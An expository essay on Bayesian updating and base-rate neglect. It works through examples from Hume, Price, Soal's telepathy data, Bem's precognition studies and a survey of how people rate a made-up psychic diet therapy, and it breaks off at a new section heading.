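# Bayesian updating and base-rate neglect in how ordinary people weigh extraordinary claims

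## Bayes' rule and what makes a claim extraordinary

Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability that determines how much new evidence should change the probability of a claim. It is named after Thomas Bayes, a British cleric whose essay on the subject was published after his death, in the 1760s. Doctors can use it to interpret diagnostic tests, many philosophers treat it as a model of rational belief, and psychologists have spent more than half a century comparing it with the judgments of people who have no training in probability. Much of that research concerns base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something was to begin with. This tendency seem likely to do the most harm with extraordinary claims, such as a cure by touch or a landing by visitors from another star, because they start out very improbable and, under Bayes' rule, only very strong evidence should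 make anyone believe them.

### The rule in odds form

The prior probability, or prior, is how probable a person thinks a claim is before seeing a piece of evidence. The posterior probability is how probable the claim is after taking that evidence into account. Bayes' rule updates the prior to the posterior using the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is equally probable either way, so it does not change the probability of the claim. A ratio below 1 means the evidence counts against the claim.

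The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A racehorse whose odds of winning are 7 to 5 has 7 chances in 12, to borrow an illustration from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003). Bayes' rule then comes down to one multiplication:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The proof is short. The probability of a claim given the evidence equals the prior times the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. The probability that the claim is false given the evidence has the same form and divisor. Dividing the first probability by the second cancels the divisor and gives the line above.

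If 15% of people have a disease, 150 of every 1,000 are sick and 850 are healthy. A test that is 80% accurate, meaning that it comes out positive for 80% of the sick and negative for 80% of the healthy, will be positive for 120 of the sick and 170 of the healthy. So 120 of the 290 positive results, or 41%, belong to sick people. In odds, the prior is 15 to 85, the likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 20%, or 4, and the posterior is 60 to 85, a probability of 41%. The cab problem, a well-known puzzle about a hit-and-run taxi, has the same numbers. Someone who concludes from "80% accurate" that a patient who tests positive is 80% likely to be ill has ignored the 15% base rate.

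If a claim has a prior probability of 1 in 10,000 and the evidence for it has a likelihood ratio of 100, the prior odds of 1 to 9,999 become posterior odds of 100 to 9,999, a probability of about 1%. This evidence is far stronger than the medical test. *Deconstructing Alien Hunting* (2023), a statistical analysis of searches for extraterrestrial life, notes that a ratio of 10 already counts as strong on a scale many statisticians use. A ratio ten times that still leaves this claim about 99% likely to be false. Making the claim as likely as not would take a ratio of 9,999. The top half of the ratio is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so the evidence would have to turn up no more than about once in 10,000 times if the claim were false. Few kinds of everyday evidence produce false positives that rarely.

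Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log(posterior odds) = log(likelihood ratio) + log(prior odds)

In base-10 logarithms of the odds, the extraordinary claim starts at about −4, the evidence adds 2, and the claim ends at −2. The medical case starts at −0.75, gains 0.60 and ends at −0.15, just short of even odds, which are 0 on this scale. A piece of evidence adds the same amount wherever a person starts, which is why Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online mathematics explainer, recommends the scale for building intuition. Enough independent evidence can overcome a low prior. A second independent piece with a likelihood ratio of 100 would bring the claim from −2 to about 0, or 50%, and a third would bring it to 99%.

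The word "evidence" has two senses that people easily confuse. Evidence with a ratio of 100 is excellent in the sense that it raises the probability of the claim, in this case about a hundredfold, but it is not enough to make the claim probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the first sense incremental evidence and the second total evidence, and notes that failing to separate them can lead to the base-rate fallacy. A sceptic who dismisses a striking report as "no evidence at all" is also making a mistake, because the report may well be evidence even if the claim is almost certainly false.

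### What counts as extraordinary

The astronomer Carl Sagan gave this idea its popular form in *Broca's Brain* (1979), where he wrote that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence." He was writing about levitation, astral projection, alien visitors and razor blades that supposedly stay sharp inside a pyramid. In terms of probability, an extraordinary claim has a very low prior, and extraordinary evidence has a very high likelihood ratio. Wright (2021), in *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, calls the maxim essentially a paraphrase of Bayes's theorem.

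Sagan never defined "extraordinary", and Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, argues that this has let people apply the word to any idea that is new or that the majority dislikes. One of his cases is the proposal that a comet or asteroid struck North America about 12,900 years ago and set off a sudden cooling. Sediments of that age contain glass and carbon spherules, extra iridium and traces of widespread fire, yet critics called the idea extraordinary and demanded evidence to match. Deming prefers a stricter meaning that he finds in David Hume's 1748 essay on miracles, where a claim is extraordinary only if a mass of existing observations directly contradicts it. The claim that lead can hang unsupported in the air is extraordinary in this sense, because people have watched lead fall countless times. The claim that a heavier-than-air machine could fly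 was not, even though people had seen many stones fall, because a stone has neither engine nor wings.

Deming is right about the contrast, which fits Bayes' rule well. A long run of uniform experience can justify a very low prior. In the simplest calculation, the starting point of *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016), the probability that the next case will be an exception after *n* cases without one is 1/(*n* + 2). After 9,998 cases, that is exactly the 1 in 10,000 used above. The probability keeps shrinking as cases accumulate but never reaches zero. If it did, no evidence could raise it, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. A claim that is merely new or unpopular has no such run of cases against it.

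His account goes wrong, I would argue on Bayesian grounds, in two places.

Deming holds that extraordinary evidence means numerous evidence, so that a million observations of falling lead could be outweighed only by a million and one of floating lead. But observations differ in strength, and one well-controlled test can have a higher likelihood ratio than a thousand glimpses. He also counts observations against a claim only if they match it in every respect, so changing a single parameter of an experiment leaves no evidence against its result. He therefore concludes that cold fusion is not an extraordinary claim. By this standard, almost no claim would be. *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (Lyons, 2013) gives the example of physicists who think they have seen energy fail to be conserved in proton collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. Nobody had collided protons at such energies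 before that machine ran, so no earlier observation would count against them on Deming's test. Lyons nonetheless expects them to produce extremely strong evidence, because the conservation of energy has held up everywhere else. Past observations can count against a claim by supporting a theory it contradicts, even if none of them match it exactly.

The best definition therefore keeps Deming's contrast but not his counting. An extraordinary claim is one that has a very low prior because it conflicts with a large body of experience. This definition excludes several kinds of surprising claim.

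Some improbable claims merely describe something rare or specific. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi, who called for "extraordinary proof" a few years before Sagan's book, points out in *On the Extraordinary* (1978) that an adult 30 inches tall would amaze most people but contradict no scientific theory. A report that ticket 4,817,203 won a fair lottery has a tiny prior probability, but some ticket had to win, and McGrew (2025) argues in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* that a witness loses no credibility by reporting that number.

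Some claims sound incredible but follow from things already known. In *Carl Sagan was wrong*, an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, McMahon concludes that every breath a person takes contains roughly one molecule from Julius Caesar's last breath, because the atmosphere mixes and nitrogen stays in it for a long time. Anyone who accepts those facts has no reason to give the conclusion a low prior.

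Some claims are unwelcome but not extraordinary. *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* (So8res, 2016), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes someone who hears from a senior manager that a new employee they had liked and recommended is failing. The listener puts the prior odds of a bad hire at 1 to 4 and the likelihood ratio of the manager's report at 10. The posterior odds are 10 to 4, a probability of about 71%, without any further evidence.

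Truzzi adds that extraordinariness comes in degrees, and that how surprising a claim feels can differ from how much it conflicts with science. Two people who call a claim "hard to believe" can therefore mean quite different things. He observes that many people find the Loch Ness Monster stranger than telepathy. Yet zoologists could accept a new large animal with little trouble, while psychologists would have to rethink much of their subject if telepathy were real.

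### Base rates and priors

A base rate is how common something is in a relevant group, such as the 15% of people who have the disease. A prior is the probability one person gives to a claim at a particular moment. The two are equal in the medical example only because nobody knows anything about the patient except that they belong to the group.

Real patients are seldom like that. Suppose the patient already has symptoms, and the doctor thinks that half of the people with such symptoms have the disease. The doctor's prior is 50%, and the test multiplies the odds of 1 to 1 by 4, so the posterior is 80%, the same answer that looked like a mistake earlier. One example on Arbital is an HIV screening test with a likelihood ratio of about 500, applied to blood donors of whom roughly 1 in 100,000 were infected (the figures come from a Chinese study that the page does not identify). A donor who tests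 positive has about a half-percent probability of being infected. According to the same page, people who seek a test because of a specific worry need different statistics. A positive result gives them a higher probability of infection because their prior is higher, though the test and the country's infection rate are the same.

Choosing the group takes judgment, because every patient belongs to many groups with different rates. The philosopher Isaac Levi raised a related point against Jonathan Koehler, a critic of the research on base-rate neglect. Levi (1996), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, distinguishes between requiring people to set their probability equal to a base rate and permitting them to do so. If people are only permitted to use the known rate, someone who starts from a different probability has not yet made an error. McCauley (1996), in *First things first*, goes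 further and denies that base rates are a special kind of information. He argues that, for a Bayesian, they differ from facts about the individual case only in coming first.

The gap is usually wider for extraordinary claims, because they often have no base rate. A doctor can look up how common a disease is, but nobody can look up the proportion of reported telepaths who turned out to be genuine. People have to build a prior from theory, experience and what others have told them, and they can revise it without seeing any new case. Wright once put the probability that an earlier technological species had lived on Earth very close to zero, because he presumed that such a species would have left obvious traces. He still thinks the probability is low, but not as low as he once did. He also asks astronomers to distinguish two claims when a colleague argues that some odd object might be alien technology.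 One is that their prior for such things is too small, and the other is that the posterior for this object is near one, so a person can accept the first and still reject the second.

### Should, do and how

Philosophers who think people *should* follow Bayes' rule defend a norm called conditionalization, which says that after learning some evidence, a person's new probability for a claim should equal the probability she previously gave it on the supposition of that evidence. She can calculate that number with Bayes' rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out the best-known defence, the Dutch book argument, which assumes that beliefs guide bets. Someone who is 75% sure of a claim and 30% sure of its denial should be willing to pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for one worth $100 if it is false. If she buys both, she pays $105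 and collects $100 whatever happens. This argument applies to probabilities that don't add up to 100%, and philosophers have extended it to probabilities that change in ways conditionalization forbids. Critics reply that a confident person may hate betting, and that avoiding losses is a practical reason to hold a belief, not a reason to think it true. Other defenders therefore appeal to accuracy: for any set of probabilities that breaks the rules of probability, there is another set that comes closer to the truth however things turn out.

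None of these arguments settles which prior a person should start with. Subjective Bayesians allow any prior that is coherent with the person's other probabilities, so for them, someone who starts by giving telepathy even odds and then updates correctly has broken no rule. Objective Bayesians also want priors to be free from bias, which roughly means spread evenly unless there is a reason to do otherwise.

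Experiments can test whether people's answers match Bayes' rule, but the result depends on the prior the experimenter uses to calculate the correct answer. An experimenter who scores 80% as an error in the medical problem assumes that the participant's prior was the 15% stated in the problem. Averages can also mislead. If half of a group answered 80% and the other half 2%, the group's mean would be 41%, the correct answer, even though no member came close to it.

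An answer that matches Bayes' rule does not show that the person's mind computed the rule. A person can reach 41% by counting imagined patients, by multiplying odds or by a lucky guess. Someone can also combine a prior with evidence exactly as the rule requires and give an answer that looks absurd, because their prior differed from the one the experimenter had in mind.

Psychologists describe two opposite errors in updating. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, gives the standard account of base-rate neglect as too much weight on the evidence and too little on the prior, and contrasts it with conservatism, in which people move away from the prior but not far enough. *Neural Implementation of Probabilistic Models of Cognition* (2015) points out that ignoring the prior completely is the same as treating every hypothesis as equally probable at the outset. Someone who does this would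 respond to evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 by raising the probability of a 1-in-10,000 claim to 99% instead of 1%. If people neglect priors this way in everyday life, they should believe extraordinary claims far too easily.

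## How a report of an unlikely event should be weighed

Most people hear extraordinary claims, such as those of levitation or telepathy, from someone else rather than witnessing the event, so the evidence they have to weigh is the fact that this person said it happened. Under Bayes' rule, the strength of that evidence is its likelihood ratio. The argument over how to calculate that ratio began in 1748, fifteen years before Bayes' essay was published.

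### Hume's maxim and Price's newspaper

In "Of Miracles", a chapter of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that people trust witnesses only because they have found that reports usually match the facts. Since they have also found, without exception, that the dead stay dead, a report of a resurrection sets one body of experience against another, and a sensible person goes with the stronger. Faced with such a report, Hume would ask whether it was more probable that the witness was lying or mistaken or that the event had happened, and would "always reject the greater miracle". He concluded that no testimony can establish a miracle unless its falsehood would be "more miraculous" than the event itself.

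Richard Price, the minister who had arranged the publication of Bayes's essay, replied in 1767. He observed that people often believe very improbable things on slight testimony, and are right to. Any particular lottery result is far less probable than a newspaper error, yet nobody doubts the result the newspaper prints. Price also imagined a newspaper that is right two times in three and reports nine uncommon events, such as a person reaching the age of 100, a death by lightning and a birth of triplets. A reader who rejects all nine reports because each event is rarer than a false report is treating a newspaper that is right six times in nine as if it were never right. Price concluded that honest testimony makes any event it reports as credible as the testimony itself, however improbable the event.

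*Hume's Abject Failure* (Earman, 2000), a philosopher of science's hostile study of Hume's chapter, reprints both texts and quotes the letter in which Hume thanked Price for an argument that was "new and plausible and ingenious, and perhaps solid". Nobody knows whether Hume ever made up his mind. Both men's cases seem hard to deny, since a reader should believe the lottery result and doubt the resurrection.

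### Counting the ways to be wrong

The clash disappears when we count the different false reports the witness could have given. McGrew works through a lottery with 100 tickets and a witness who has a 75% probability of naming the winner correctly. Suppose the witness says that ticket 1 won. If it did, the probability of this report is 75%. If another ticket won, the witness must make a mistake, which has a probability of 25%, and must also pick ticket 1 from the 99 wrong numbers. The probability of the report is then 25% divided by 99, or 1 in 396. The likelihood ratio is therefore 297. The prior odds that ticket 1 won are 1 to 99, so the posterior odds are 3 to 1.

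Price's conclusion holds exactly in this case. It would also hold with a million tickets, because adding tickets lowers the prior and the probability of this particular mistake by the same proportion.

Suppose the same witness is asked a question with only two answers, whether an event with a prior probability of 1 in 100 happened, and says that it did. The witness is wrong 25% of the time whether or not the event happened. Because there is only one wrong answer, the witness will falsely report the event in 25% of the cases where it did not happen.

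| | 100-ticket lottery | Yes-or-no event |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Probability of the report if true | 75% | 75% |
| Probability of the report if false | about 0.25% | 25% |
| Likelihood ratio | 297 | 3 |
| Posterior probability | 75% | about 3% |

The event happens on 100 of every 10,000 occasions, and the witness reports it on 75 of them. The witness also reports it on 2,475 of the 9,900 occasions when it doesn't happen. Only 75 of the 2,550 reports are true.

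Price overlooked the base rate. He claimed that when a witness who is right nine times in ten reports that someone drew a black ball, the odds are 9 to 1 that the report is true, whether the heap held 67 white balls and 33 black or 99 white and one black. If the witness can only say "black" or "white", the odds for the second heap are 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11. Earman makes the same point with an urn that holds one white ball and 999 black ones. When a 90% reliable witness reports a white ball, the probability that it was white is 1 in 112.

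An extraordinary claim could resemble either the lottery or the urn. McGrew distinguishes events that are merely specific, like the lottery result, from events that are improbable "by type", meaning less probable than the other things that might have happened instead. A neighbour walking a collie named Daisy is merely specific, but a neighbour walking an elephant named Daisy is improbable by type. In McGrew's view, an abduction by aliens is also improbable by type. Earman is more cautious about miracles. If a witness says that a man walked across a lake, we can picture the alternative as an empty lake, which looks the same every time, and then the urn is the right comparison. But a man held up by thin wires from a balloon would look different from an empty lake, and the more such alternatives there are, the closer the case comes to the lottery.

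McGrew's calculation also implies that, once someone has made a report, the probability that they spoke truly on this occasion equals the probability that the event happened. In the lottery, the probability of the event rises from 1% to the witness's 75%. In the yes-or-no case, it rises only from 1% to about 3%, and confidence in the witness falls from 75% to the same figure. A report can therefore make a claim more probable while making the person who reports it less credible. Psychologists have tested whether listeners revise their trust in this way.

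The figure of 297 assumes that the witness has no reason to prefer one wrong number to another. McGrew changes the story so that the announcer's brother holds ticket 1 and has threatened to harm her if she names another. If ticket 1 wins, the probability that she names it is 85%. If it loses, the probability that she reports falsely is 25%, and 40% of her false reports name ticket 1. The likelihood ratio falls from 297 to 8.5, and the probability that her brother won when she names his ticket is about 8%. If she names ticket 2 instead, against her interest, the probability that ticket 2 won is about 83%. Price had similarly thought that people would believe at once that number 1,500 came first out of the wheel but would hesitate over number 1. The two are equally improbable, but he thought number 1 made a better story and so gave people more reason to suspect an invention.

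### What is left of the maxim

Earman (1993), in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*, also objects to Hume's claim that uniform experience is a "proof". He suggests that in Bayesian terms this gives any exception to a well-tested law a probability of zero. No testimony could then support a miracle, and no experiment could support a surprising scientific discovery. Physicists have spent a great deal of time and money looking for proton decay, which nobody has ever seen, and the search would make no sense if they gave it a probability of zero.

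The maxim is also ambiguous. "The falsehood of the testimony" may mean that the event did not happen, given that the witness has reported it. Then the maxim only means that people should believe a report when it is more probably true than false, which is correct but doesn't help anyone who does not already know how probable the report is. George Campbell, who answered Hume in 1762, thought this was certainly true but "the least significant" truth that anyone had ever announced so solemnly. If the phrase instead means the witness's general rate of error, the maxim is informative, but the lottery is a counterexample.

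In *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, Millican (2025) accepts that Hume's maxim is "technically mistaken" because Hume overlooked how many ways a report can be false, but he tries to repair it. In one of his examples, a newspaper reports a daily draw with four possible results and spreads its mistakes evenly over the three wrong ones, so the maxim is out by a factor of three. His version compares the event's prior probability with the probability of a false report *of that very event* if the event had not happened. Testimony can make an improbable event more probable than not only if the false report is less probable than the event was beforehand. McGrew's lottery witness meets this condition because the false report has a probability of 1 in 396 and the event has a prior probability of 1 in 100. The yes-or-no witness does not, because the probability of a false report is 1 in 4.

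Earman's algebra gives the exact condition. A report makes an event more probable than not when

prior > probability of the report if false × (1 − prior) / probability of the report if true

For an extraordinary claim, the last fraction is usually about 1 or a little more, which is why Millican's simpler comparison works. With Earman's illustrative prior of 1 in 100 million, the witness must be someone who would falsely make this report less than once in 100 million times. Hume spent the second half of his chapter on why religious witnesses fall short of such standards, including the pleasure of telling wonders, self-deception and lies in a good cause. Earman grants that this caution is sensible but denies that it amounts to a principle, because another person can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and think a particular witness far less likely to be wrong.

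Millican is more sympathetic to Hume, and credits him with recognizing the importance of base rates more than two centuries before psychologists made the point famous. Hume's maxim gives the right answer for a yes-or-no medical test, which can be wrong in only one way.

Millican disagrees with Hume about where the prior for a miracle comes from. Hume took it from the uniform experience that the dead stay dead. But a Christian agrees that the dead stay dead and believes that God set the rule aside once, so the rule cannot settle the dispute between them. Millican thinks disbelief is justified because we lack good evidence that anything supernatural has ever intervened anywhere. He also thinks the right testimony could overturn that disbelief. If people in every inhabited country recorded the stars moving to spell out a verse of John's Gospel in Greek, and the accounts later reached England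 by separate ships, the accounts together could be convincing proof of a miracle. This seems right, and it matters when judging people who believe in miracles. Two people can agree on every observed case and still start with very different priors because they disagree about what kind of world produced the cases.

### Many witnesses

Charles Babbage, the designer of early calculating machines, argued in 1838 that enough independent witnesses could overcome any improbability Hume might assign to a miracle. The likelihood ratios of independent witnesses multiply. If each has a ratio of 3 to 1, like the witness in the yes-or-no case, five of them raise a prior of 1 in 100 to about 71%, and 17 raise a prior of 1 in 100 million to about 56%. Earman points out that the witnesses do not have to be reliable in the ordinary sense. People who would report a miracle 60% of the time when none had happened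 still add support if they would report it more often, say 90% of the time, when one had.

Earman is uneasy about where this leads. He notes that an alarming proportion of Americans tell pollsters that aliens have abducted them, and says that even hundreds of millions of witnesses would not convince him, although pieces of a flying saucer might. A Bayesian who keeps the prior above zero has to justify this, most naturally by doubting that the witnesses are independent. Witnesses are independent only if, given whether the event happened, one person's report doesn't change the probability of another's. People who have watched the same films or heard the same sermon do not meet this condition. If a single shared cause could make all of them say the same thing, a thousand reports may be little more evidence than one. Millican expects the same difficulty with the miracles of any popular religion,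 because an atheist has obvious reason to doubt the witnesses' independence.

Hume imagined two cases of widely reported unlikely events. He would accept that the whole earth was dark for eight days from the first of January 1600 if authors in every language agreed on it and travellers brought home the same tradition from everywhere. He would not accept that Queen Elizabeth died, lay buried for a month and then returned to govern England for three years, even on the word of her physicians, her court and Parliament. He would say that the death had been "pretended". Earman doubts that Hume could hold this position against Babbage's result. But the cases differ in a way that matters to a Bayesian, because a court can stage a funeral while nobody can stage a worldwide darkness. In the Elizabeth case, testimony from more courtiers does little to rule out a plot among them.

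### When a surprising claim is strong evidence

So far we have taken the witness's error rate as given. In *A Model of Extraordinary Claims*, the economist Robin Hanson asks what leads people to make surprising claims at all. He wrote it during a dispute with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, about when to apply the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Yudkowsky thought it applied to claims with a very low prior probability, while Hanson thought it applied to any subject on which people too easily claim more than their evidence supports. In terms of Bayes' rule, Yudkowsky was concerned with the prior odds and Hanson with the probability of a false report.

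In Hanson's model, the sizes of disasters roughly follow a power law: the probability that a disaster kills more than *x* people is proportional to *x* raised to the power −*v*. If *v* is 1, disasters ten times as deadly are a tenth as common. Someone receives imperfect information about the size of the next disaster and announces an estimate. They gain attention in proportion to the logarithm of the size they announce, and they also gain from being accurate. They are not perfectly rational, so their announcements vary randomly around the one that would serve them best.

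A listener who knows all this should make two corrections. The first removes the exaggeration that comes from wanting attention. The second is needed even if the speaker has no such motive. Small disasters are more common than large ones, so a large announced figure more often comes from overstating a smaller disaster by mistake than from understating a larger one. On the logarithmic scale, the second correction is *v* times the variance of the speaker's scatter (Hanson's post gives the standard deviation, but the calculation gives the variance).

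The less accurate a speaker's figures usually are, the more a listener should discount them. If *v* is 1 and a speaker announces a million deaths, the listener's best estimate is about 620,000 when the speaker's figures are typically off by a factor of two, but only about 5,000 when they are typically off by a factor of ten.

The proportional discount in this model does not depend on how unlikely the claim is. If a steady speaker announces a billion deaths, the figure should be reduced by the same percentage as if the speaker had announced a thousand. This follows from the power law, under which each tenfold increase in size lowers the prior probability by the same factor. The constant discount would not hold for something like human height, where the prior falls much faster, so a report of a nine-foot man needs a bigger correction than a report of a seven-foot one. Hanson accepted that other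 models might give other results. He also admitted that he had not shown his main claim, that the desire for attention distorts claims more than random error does. The model fits claims about how large something is better than claims about whether something like telepathy exists.

People can safely believe most of the odd things they hear, because hardly anyone says something surprising about a dull subject without a reason. For example, a colleague who mentions a heron on the office roof has probably seen one.

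Hanson later extended the model to chains of people who pass a claim along, as from a researcher to a referee to an editor to a reporter, and found that the error grows exponentially with the length of the chain. Earman recounts an older, cruder version of this worry. In 1699, John Craig estimated how fast the Gospel stories lose force as people hand them down, and used the rate to calculate a date for the Second Coming, assuming that Christ would return before the evidence ran out. Hume, though a skeptic about miracles, defended the Gospels on this point, arguing that printers and copyists are all links of the same kind, so a long chain of them need not destroy the evidence.

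### Rival explanations put a ceiling on belief

In the 1940s the British mathematician Samuel Soal tested a woman named Gloria Stewart, who tried to guess which of five cards another person was looking at. She was right in 9,410 of 37,100 trials, compared with about 7,420 expected by chance. In *Probability Theory*, the physicist Edwin Jaynes (2003) calculated that this result is more than 25 standard deviations from what chance would give, and that a steady success rate of just over 25% makes it about 10¹³⁶ times more probable than a rate of 20% does. It seems that even someone who gave telepathy a prior probability of 1 in a billion would have to end up certain of it.

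Jaynes did not believe in Stewart's telepathy, and he did not think this broke Bayes' rule. The enormous ratio compares telepathy only with luck. Someone may also have cheated, made recording errors, or unintentionally given Stewart clues, and any of these could produce a 25% success rate just as well.

Suppose that fraud has a prior of 1 in 1,000, that telepathy has a prior of 1 in a billion, and that both predict the hits equally well. Before the experiment, fraud is a million times more probable than telepathy. The likelihood ratio between them is 1, so afterwards fraud is still a million times more probable. Another 37,100 trials, or another million, would not change this. The hits rule out luck, and nearly all the probability that luck loses goes to fraud. If the two explanations always predict the same data, the probability of telepathy can never rise above

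prior of telepathy / (prior of telepathy + prior of fraud)

which is about one in a million here. The likelihood ratio for telepathy against *everything else* gives the same answer. If telepathy is false, there is still a probability of about 1 in 1,000 that someone cheated and produced these results, so the ratio cannot exceed about 1,000, whatever the comparison with luck may be.

Jaynes concluded that the more sensational the results of telepathy research are, the more firmly a sceptical reader will believe that something was wrong with the experiment. To persuade that reader, researchers need evidence that telepathy predicts better than fraud does, which more hits under the same conditions would not provide. If sceptics from several laboratories supervised the trials so closely that a cheat would succeed only once in a million attempts, a high success rate would make telepathy as likely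 as fraud.

Suspicion of Soal turned out to be reasonable. In 1978 Betty Markwick re-examined his records and found evidence that he had manipulated the data in an earlier series with a different subject, Basil Shackleton.

### Bem's precognition experiments

The ceiling matters even when nobody suspects fraud. *Feeling the Future*, by the social psychologist Daryl Bem (2011), reported nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, in which later events seemed to affect earlier responses. In one of them, 100 students guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and the computer chose the position only after the guess. They found erotic pictures 53.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, and did no better than chance with other pictures. Eight of the nine experiments gave statistically significant results. Bem used methods that were standard in psychology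 at the time, so psychologists had to either accept precognition or explain what had gone wrong.

In *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2011) replied that statistical significance is a poor measure of evidence because it ignores how probable the data would be if the effect were real. They recalculated Bem's ten main tests as likelihood ratios. One gave substantial support to precognition, three gave substantial support to chance, and six gave only weak evidence either way. Even if the data had favoured precognition by 19 to 1, a prior probability of 10⁻²⁰, which they used for illustration, would have risen only to about 2 in 10¹⁹.

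Rouder and Morey (2011), in *A Bayes Factor Meta-Analysis of Bem's ESP Claim*, thought this reanalysis was too hard on Bem in one respect. It tested each experiment separately, so it missed how several weak results that point the same way can add up to a strong one. When they combined the experiments, the ratio in favour of precognition was about 3 for neutral stimuli, less than 2 for erotic ones, and about 40 for emotional stimuli that were not erotic. They called the last figure noteworthy but still orders of magnitude too small to overcome appropriate skepticism about ESP. It would raise a prior of 1 in 10,000 to about 0.4%, and a prior of 1 in a billion to about 1 in 25 million.

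Bem and two statisticians, Jessica Utts and Wesley Johnson, answered with a combined ratio of more than 13,000. The ratios of 40 and 13,000 differ partly because the teams combined different experiments and partly because they defined "precognition is real" differently. If precognition could have an effect of almost any size, the hypothesis spreads its probability over many results that Bem did not get, so the result he did get supports it less. Bem's team reasonably assumed that any real effect would be small, as effects in psychology usually are, which concentrates the probability near the observed result. But even a ratio of 13,000 would raise a prior of 1 in a billion only to about 1 in 75,000.

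All of these ratios also compare precognition with pure chance, as the huge ratio for Stewart did. Wagenmakers and colleagues argued that Bem had, in part, looked for patterns in his data and then tested them on the same participants. A researcher who does this in good faith can get a run of significant results even if there is no real effect. Suppose ordinary habits of this kind had a 1 in 10 chance of producing results like Bem's. The likelihood ratio for precognition against everything else then could not exceed 10, so multiplying the prior odds by 40 or 13,000 would be wrong.

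Replication can separate these explanations, because exploring one set of data does not make a pattern return in new participants. *Correcting the Past* (Galak, LeBoeuf, Nelson and colleagues, 2012) reports seven new versions of Bem's experiments on memory, in which people practised a list of words only after being tested on it. Across 3,289 participants, the average effect was close to zero.

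## How improbable extraordinary claims seem to ordinary people

A reader who shares the prior of 10⁻²⁰ that Wagenmakers and colleagues used for precognition can reasonably still disbelieve in it after reading all nine of Bem's experiments, while a reader who starts at even odds should be convinced by a single good one. Psychologists have estimated people's priors both by asking them directly and by measuring how much evidence it takes to convince them. The estimates from the two methods differ by a factor of several hundred.

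### A diet by telepathy

Thompson and Radell (2021), in *Acceptance of anomalous research findings*, had 600 people read a short news article about a new psychotherapy for weight loss. Nearly all came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They had 47 nationalities and an average age of 27, and just over half were students. Half of the 600 read about cognitive behavioural therapy, which other research has shown can help people lose weight. The other half read about "psychic reinforcement therapy", a treatment Thompson and Radell made up, which supposedly used telepathy to send "diet-enhancing messages directly into the mind of the dieter".

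Each article came in three versions, with 100 readers for each. In one, the trial was still running. In another, it had produced a statistically significant benefit, described in the cautious language of ordinary science news. The third added a comment from the researchers who had supposedly run the trial. They said the conventional therapy rested on sound principles and its result was probably not a fluke, but the psychic therapy had no such basis and its result probably was a fluke. Readers then rated how likely it was that the therapy helped people lose weight, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.

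| Average rating | Conventional therapy | Psychic therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Trial still running | 53.8% | 47.8% |
| Positive result | 69.2% | 63.1% |
| Positive result with the researchers' comment | 66.6% | 48.5% |

Without any results, the psychic therapy's average was 47.8%, or odds of 0.92 to 1. With a positive trial, it was 63.1%, or odds of 1.71 to 1. The trial therefore multiplied the odds by about 1.9, as it did for the conventional therapy. This is modest compared with the likelihood ratio of 3 in Thompson and Radell's worked example for a significant result with a *p*-value of 0.017.

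A reader who gave the psychic therapy a prior of 1 in 100 and multiplied the odds by 1.9 would have ended at about 2%. Reaching 63% from that prior would have required treating a single news story as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 170. The averages give no sign that anyone overrated the trial this much. Readers updated by the same sensible amount for both therapies, but they did not start with a low prior for the psychic one.

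Thompson and Radell instead describe the result as neglect of plausibility and connect it with base-rate neglect. Their average ratings fit both descriptions equally well, because a reader who thinks telepathy is nonsense but ignores this when answering will give the same ratings as one who thinks it is as likely as not.

On psychic phenomena in general, 26% of readers agreed to some extent that telepathy exists, and 52% agreed that many people have extrasensory perception. Readers who believed more in such things rated the psychic therapy higher (a correlation of 0.43), so they did bring some of their own beliefs to the task. Yet even the readers who believed least gave the therapy an average of 34% without results and 52% with a positive trial, so their odds roughly doubled, much like everyone else's. That 34% is a surprisingly high prior for people who mostly reject psychic powers.

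The wording may explain part of it. The question began "Based on the information in the article", and one of the paper's reviewers suggested that some people had taken this literally and set aside what they knew about telepathy. A reader could also reject telepathy and still expect dieters to do better once told they were getting psychic help. The scale had no options between 0% and 10%, so nobody could enter a prior like 1 in 1,000. Each person read only one article, so the ratio of 1.9 compares groups and may not match any individual's change of mind.

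Thompson and Radell scored the readers on their experience with statistics and found almost no relation between the score and the ratings. Among those who read of a positive trial of the psychic therapy, the most experienced third or so gave it 62.4% on average and the least experienced 56.0%. This makes sense if the trouble lies in the prior, since a statistics course teaches people how to read a test result, not whether minds can send messages.

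The researchers' comment lowered the average for the psychic therapy from 63.1% to 48.5%, almost exactly where it stood before there were any results. Readers seem to have accepted that the trial was worthless as evidence and gone back to thinking that the therapy had about an even chance of working. But the comment had also told them that there was no good reason to expect the therapy to work, which should have taken them well below half, and this apparently did not sway them.

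### Psychic coins and drugged rats

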